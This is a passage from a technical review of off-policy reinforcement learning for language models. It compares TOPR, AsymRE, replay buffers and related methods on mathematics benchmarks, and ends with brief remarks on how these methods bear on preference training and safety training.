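$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\big[w(y)\,r(y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y)\big],\qquad w(y)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } r(y)\ge 0\\ \min\!\big(1,\pi(y)/\mu(y)\big) & \text{if } r(y)<0.\end{cases}$$

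TOPR gives every success full weight, however unlikely it is under π, but reduces a failure's weight as the model becomes less likely to produce it. If a wrong answer had a probability of 1% under μ and now has 0.01% under π, TOPR gives it a hundredth of its original weight, whereas AsymRE leaves its weight unchanged. TOPR requires μ(*y*) for every failure, so it cannot use wrong answers written by people.

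Le Roux and colleagues prove that without this fading, the objective has no upper limit if any answer has a negative advantage, because it keeps rising as that answer's probability approaches zero. A baseline then prevents this only if it is at or below the lowest reward, but at that level training no longer suppresses failures. By this standard, even AsymRE's shift of −0.1 is unsafe. The two theories are compatible because in the idealised model of Arnal and colleagues, the probabilities settle while the logits keep growing. This growth may do more harm in a real network, where all answers share parameters.

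They tested TOPR by training Llama 3 8B on a fixed set of its own answers, with rewards of −1 and 1 and no KL penalty. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, plain REINFORCE improved at first, then collapsed, and most of its output was degenerate by the end. PPO made little progress. TOPR kept improving and was substantially more accurate with failures in the data than without them.

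Le Roux and colleagues also varied the baseline, which changes the share of the training weight that goes to successes. TOPR did best when this share was 10–20% and became markedly worse above 50%. With these rewards, a baseline equal to the average reward makes the share exactly 50%, whatever the success rate. AsymRE works with a share above 50% but collapses below it, where TOPR does best. TOPR can learn so much from failures because it stops suppressing them once the model has learned to avoid them.

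### Tests by other researchers

Yao and colleagues ran AsymRE on GSM8K with a 1.5B Qwen model and a shift of 0.1. They tested it with μ refreshed at intervals and with a constant lag between generating an answer and training on it, as happens when rewards arrive late. They conclude from the learning curves that the method works in both settings.

They also found that GRPO slowed down drastically on stale answers as clipping removed more and more tokens. Widening the clipping range from 0.8–1.2 to 0.4–3.0 in a version without importance ratios sped up training without making it unstable, except when all the data came from the starting model. Arnal and colleagues do not report the clipping range of their GRPO runs, and a wider one might have reduced AsymRE's advantage over GRPO.

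Lei, Cheng and Tao (2026) ran a harder test in *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio*. Their method, MinPRO, multiplies each token's importance ratio by the smallest ratio earlier in the answer. If the current model would have been very unlikely to write an earlier token, the tokens after it count for less. They trained Qwen3-8B-Base on 17,000 mathematics problems with stale answers and measured its average pass@1 on seven benchmarks.

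| Method | Answers 32–47 updates old | Answers 64–79 updates old |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 46.4% | 47.0% |
| AsymRE, adapted | 48.4% | 47.2% |
| MinPRO | 59.4% | 58.3% |

GRPO scored 57.8% when the answers were at most 15 updates old, so the adapted AsymRE recovered little of the performance lost to staleness. However, Lei and colleagues tested a rather different version of the method, in which they lowered the baseline by half the distance between the group's average and its lowest reward, and divided the advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If half the answers are correct, this lowers the baseline by 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, five times the shift that Arnal and colleagues recommend. Lei and colleagues report only this setting. They also allowed answers ten times as long and used a learning rate about 17 times as high as the one Arnal and colleagues used for Llama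 8B. The result is evidence against lowering the baseline as a general fix for staleness, but it is weaker evidence about the original method.

Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) are more critical in *Don't Let Gains FADE*, though two of them, Cohen and Synnaeve, also worked on SPO. They write AsymRE's baseline as the average reward plus δ and class it among methods that give failures extra weight. In their experiments on competitive programming, such methods learned fast at first, but their rewards eventually degraded and pass@100 fell. Giving failures extra weight corresponds to raising the baseline, so this result supports Arnal and colleagues' advice against raising it.

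Decugis and colleagues' findings on variety are harder to reconcile with AsymRE. Entropy collapsed faster when they gave successes more weight than failures, whereas Arnal and colleagues found that it fell faster with higher baselines, which put more weight on failures. Decugis and colleagues trained online with PPO-style clipping and rescaled the weight of failures instead of shifting the baseline. Any of these differences could explain the disagreement, but neither paper tests which one does.

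## Does reusing old answers save computation, and is it done in practice?

The methods described so far change what a model learns from an old answer. In their replay paper, Arnal and colleagues ask how many times a model should train on an answer if generating it takes much more computation than training on it.

Their system splits the hardware between inference workers and trainers, and neither has to wait for the other. The workers continuously generate answers and add them to a fixed-size buffer, where each new answer replaces the oldest one. The trainers sample batches uniformly at random from the buffer and leave the answers there for later batches.

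Suppose *R* new answers arrive for each update, a batch contains *B* answers and the buffer holds *N*. An answer then stays in the buffer for *N*/*R* updates, and trainers use it *B*/*R* times on average, a number called the replay ratio. A larger buffer spreads the same average number of uses over more updates. With 64 new answers per update, batches of 128 and a buffer of 640, an answer stays for ten updates and trainers use it twice on average. Because the sampling is random, about a tenth of the answers never appear in a batch.

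### What a second use saves

*RL Experience Replay* compares two ways of dividing eight GPUs. Let *c* be the compute needed to generate an answer divided by the compute needed to train on it. If *c* is 3, a system without a buffer keeps all eight GPUs busy by using six to generate and two to train. A buffer allows other divisions because the training GPUs can reuse old answers when they run out of new ones. The table counts the compute for training on one batch as 1 and adds an even split for comparison.

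| GPUs generating and training | Cost per update | Average uses per answer | Extra updates that would cancel the saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 and 2 | 4.00 | 1.0 | – |
| 5 and 3 | 2.67 | 1.8 | 50% |
| 4 and 4 | 2.00 | 3.0 | 100% |

Moving one GPU from generation to training cuts the computation per update by a third. Replay then reduces total computation if the model needs less than 50% more updates to reach the same accuracy.

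How many more it needs depends on how much worse the old answers are. The theory in the replay paper treats training as noisy gradient descent on a smooth objective. It assumes that the bias from an old answer is at most proportional to how far the parameters have moved since the model wrote it, and that the noise grows with the answer's age. Answers in the buffer are also correlated, since the older ones helped train the model that wrote the newer ones. Under these assumptions, the variance of an update is at most

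$$\bar\sigma^2\!\left(\frac NR\right)\left(\frac1B+\frac1N+\frac{\rho}{R}\right),$$

where σ̄² is the variance from a single answer, which rises with the time answers stay in the buffer, and ρ measures the correlation. A larger buffer therefore has two opposite effects. It makes the answers older, which increases the first factor, but it also makes them more diverse, which reduces the 1/*N* term. Generating more answers per update reduces both their age and the correlation term, but costs more.

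Multiplying this bound by the cost of an update, *B* + *cR*, gives a measure of how much computation the training needs. The replay ratio that minimises it is

$$\frac BR=\sqrt{\frac{c}{\rho+R/N}}.$$

The best number of uses is greater than 1 whenever *c* exceeds ρ + *R*/*N*, in which case strict on-policy training, which uses each answer once, is suboptimal. If generation takes four times as much computation, the best number of uses doubles. It also depends heavily on ρ, which is hard to know in advance. With *c* = 3 and answers that stay for ten updates, the formula gives 3.9 uses if ρ is 0.1 and only 1.7 if ρ is 1.

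The formula minimises an upper bound related to the size of the gradient, which is not the same as maximising accuracy. It also applies in the limit of very small learning rates, where the parameters barely move while an answer is in the buffer. At larger learning rates, the proof requires the learning rate multiplied by the time an answer stays in the buffer to be below a fixed limit, so keeping answers twice as long halves the maximum learning rate. The theory does not distinguish successes from failures, so it cannot predict the collapse that AsymRE's lower baseline prevents.

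### Slower learning, cheaper updates

Arnal and colleagues tested the buffer by training models such as Qwen2.5-7B on MATH. With replay, the model gained slightly less from each update, but the reduction in compute per update more than compensated. According to *RL Experience Replay*, a well-tuned buffer reduced inference compute by up to 40% without losing accuracy. If generation accounts for three quarters of total compute, a 40% reduction saves about 30% overall.

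Larger buffers made learning slower but more stable, and sometimes led to a higher peak accuracy. Replay also preserved the policy's entropy and improved pass@k for larger *k* more than pass@1. *RL Experience Replay* attributes this to older answers keeping the model from overfitting to its latest output. Slower learning could also delay a loss of variety, although that alone would not explain a higher peak.

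The standard runs used GRPO, whose importance ratios become noisier as answers age. Replacing it with AsymRE made learning more stable at high replay ratios. Reserving part of the buffer for correct answers also helped, which fits the idea that old incorrect answers do more harm than old correct ones.

### Replay in other hands

In *ReFlow*, Tian, Su and colleagues (2026) object that Arnal and colleagues tested replay at limited scale and scope and without optimising the whole system. *ReFlow* also tests a simple form of replay that fills a fixed fraction of each batch with answers from the previous step. A 4B Qwen3 model trained this way on mathematics learned more slowly and ended with worse performance than one trained without replay. The reused answers were only one step old, so limiting their age may not be enough to prevent this harm.

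ReFlow limits reused answers to at most half of each batch, gives them half the normal weight in the loss, and takes them only from the two latest versions of the model. It also moves GPUs between generation and training within seconds as the workload changes. On mathematics problems, with models of 8B to 32B parameters and up to 128 GPUs, it processed 1.19 to 2.06 times as many tokens per second as competing systems and reached similar training rewards.

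That measure favours replay because it counts a reused token as much as a new one. The reward curves are better evidence. They show that the 8B model reached a similar reward substantially earlier in wall-clock time. But scheduling and the movable GPUs also contributed to this speedup, so not all of it came from replay.

Yoo, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO*, tested replay on Qwen3 models with 0.6B, 1.7B and 4B parameters. Sampling uniformly from a pool of fresh and old answers gave no consistent improvement over GRPO without replay. For the 4B model, average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks was 26.9% with uniform replay and 27.8% without replay, a difference smaller than the variation between training runs.

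Their own method keeps all the fresh answers in each batch and adds half as many old ones. It discards answers more than ten updates old and, from the rest, favours those with the largest advantages, positive or negative. If one of eight attempts at a problem succeeds, its advantage is seven times the size of each failure's, so the method is more likely to replay the success than any one failure. The method raised the 4B model's average to 29.4%, though results again varied considerably between runs, and a single run with an 8B model showed no gain.

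Each update in this method needs as many new answers as a GRPO update, and more training, so the method can save computation only by needing fewer updates. Yoo and colleagues found some evidence that it does. With equal training computation, the 4B model was 0.75 percentage points more accurate on four competition benchmarks with replay than without it, despite training on only 86% as many prompts.

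Other researchers use replay mainly to improve accuracy. Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *ExGRPO*, report average gains over on-policy training of 3.5 points on mathematical benchmarks and 7.6 on general ones. The average training step took 19% longer for a 7B model and 2% longer for a 1.5B model. Storing about 202,000 answers took little memory (1.77 GB). *RLEP* (2025) first trains a model in the ordinary way, collects its verified correct answers and mixes them with fresh ones in a second run. This makes sense if the first run has already happened, but otherwise the computation used in that run has to be subtracted from any saving.

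*Le Critique* (2026) applies replay to a separate value model and limits each answer to two uses. Training remained stable with more uses, but the system generated new answers fast enough to keep the value trainer supplied without further reuse. This agrees with the compute formula, under which there is little reason to reuse answers when generating new ones takes little compute.

### How on-policy is current practice?

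According to the June 2026 survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, off-policy training with a learned value model remains largely unexplored for language models. But many systems meant to train on fresh answers use slightly stale ones. Most of these systems use each answer only once, so training on stale answers is much more common than replay.

PipelineRL, a widely used design, sends new parameters to the inference workers while they are still generating answers. The beginning and end of an answer can therefore come from different versions of the model. *Apriel-Reasoner* used this design to keep its data nearly on-policy without leaving hardware idle. *Avalon-M1*, a training report from November 2026, describes a similar setup in which a group of answers may finish several model updates after it started. Its developers applied no off-policy constraint.

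*Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) separates the lag that builds up while the model writes an answer from the lag that builds up while the finished answer waits for the trainer. Long answers increase the first, and a replay buffer increases the second by design. In experiments that allowed answers up to *k* updates old, a larger *k* slowed early learning.

Engineers still rely on importance ratios to handle this lag. NVIDIA's *Train with Async GRPO*, the documentation for its asynchronous training mode, lists the importance-sampling correction as "required for convergence". SPO, AGRO and AsymRE do not rely on these ratios.

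### What developers do with stale failures

At least one major developer discards some stale failures but keeps all stale successes. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes generating a large batch of answers and splitting it into smaller ones for several updates, so the later updates use slightly old data. The training code measures how far the current policy has diverged from the one that generated each answer, and it ignores answers that have a negative advantage and a divergence above a threshold.

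DeepSeek justifies the rule by arguing that a model learns most from its own mistakes, while failures from a very different policy can mislead or destabilise it. The intuition behind AsymRE is similar, but AsymRE lowers the baseline for every answer, whereas DeepSeek's rule leaves recent failures at full strength. DeepSeek reports that the rule stabilised some training runs.

*ASymPO* (Liu, Yao and colleagues at Huawei, 2026) provides further evidence that stale failures need less weight. The researchers trained three models of 1.7B to 4B parameters asynchronously on MATH, using the group's average reward as the baseline and no importance ratios. All three collapsed, as AsymRE's seven runs without a shift had. When the researchers reduced the weight of failures to a fifth, all three trained stably and finished within 1.3 points of GRPO on average accuracy.

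They blame the collapse on failed answers that the current model is now very unlikely to produce. The log-probabilities of these answers are large negative numbers, so they dominate the loss even when the advantages sum to zero. Their main method, which divides each answer's loss by its average negative log-probability per token, also prevented collapse. The explanation is less certain than the result, because the parameters move according to the gradient, not the size of the loss.

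None of these similarities shows that the Meta papers influenced other developers. DeepSeek presents its rule as an addition to GRPO, and Liu and colleagues cite Retrace and IMPALA but none of the four Meta papers. Ritter and colleagues do cite AsymRE, and both Tian and colleagues and Yoo and colleagues cite the replay paper. These citations are evidence that researchers are interested in the methods, but not that any company has used them to train a released model.

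### From checkable answers to human preferences

The four Meta papers tested their language model methods on mathematics or programming, where a program can check the answers. Human feedback is slower and more expensive to collect, so reusing it could save more. Reuse could also do more damage when the rewards come from a model trained on human judgements. If that model gives a high score to a persuasive but false answer, replay trains the language model on the mistake several times. A buffer that reserves space for high-scoring answers would keep the false answer even longer.

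In the 2024 comparison of online and offline preference training, fresh answers worked better than a fixed dataset. The comparison didn't include a buffer of recent answers, so it doesn't settle whether replay would work. Yoo et al. and Liu et al. both list learned reward models among the settings they did not test.

Developers training a model to avoid harmful behaviour may want to use harmful answers written by other models, or by people testing for weaknesses, as examples of failure. If the current model would almost never write those answers, AsymRE's reasoning suggests that the model would learn little from them. Making one wrong answer less likely can also make another, absent from the data, more likely, as in the three-answer example in the first section. None of the Meta experiments tests whether this happens with harmful answers.

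The benefits of variety may not carry over either. Pass@k requires only one correct answer, but a safety test might check whether any of the *k* answers is harmful, so a method could improve pass@k without improving the safety result.

Reducing the computation needed for training also affects safety by making capable models easier to build. Yoo and colleagues call such efficiency gains dual-use because they lower the cost of reasoning models for harmful purposes as well as beneficial ones. Tian and colleagues suggest that updates requiring less computation could make more intensive training practical, including recursive self-improvement.
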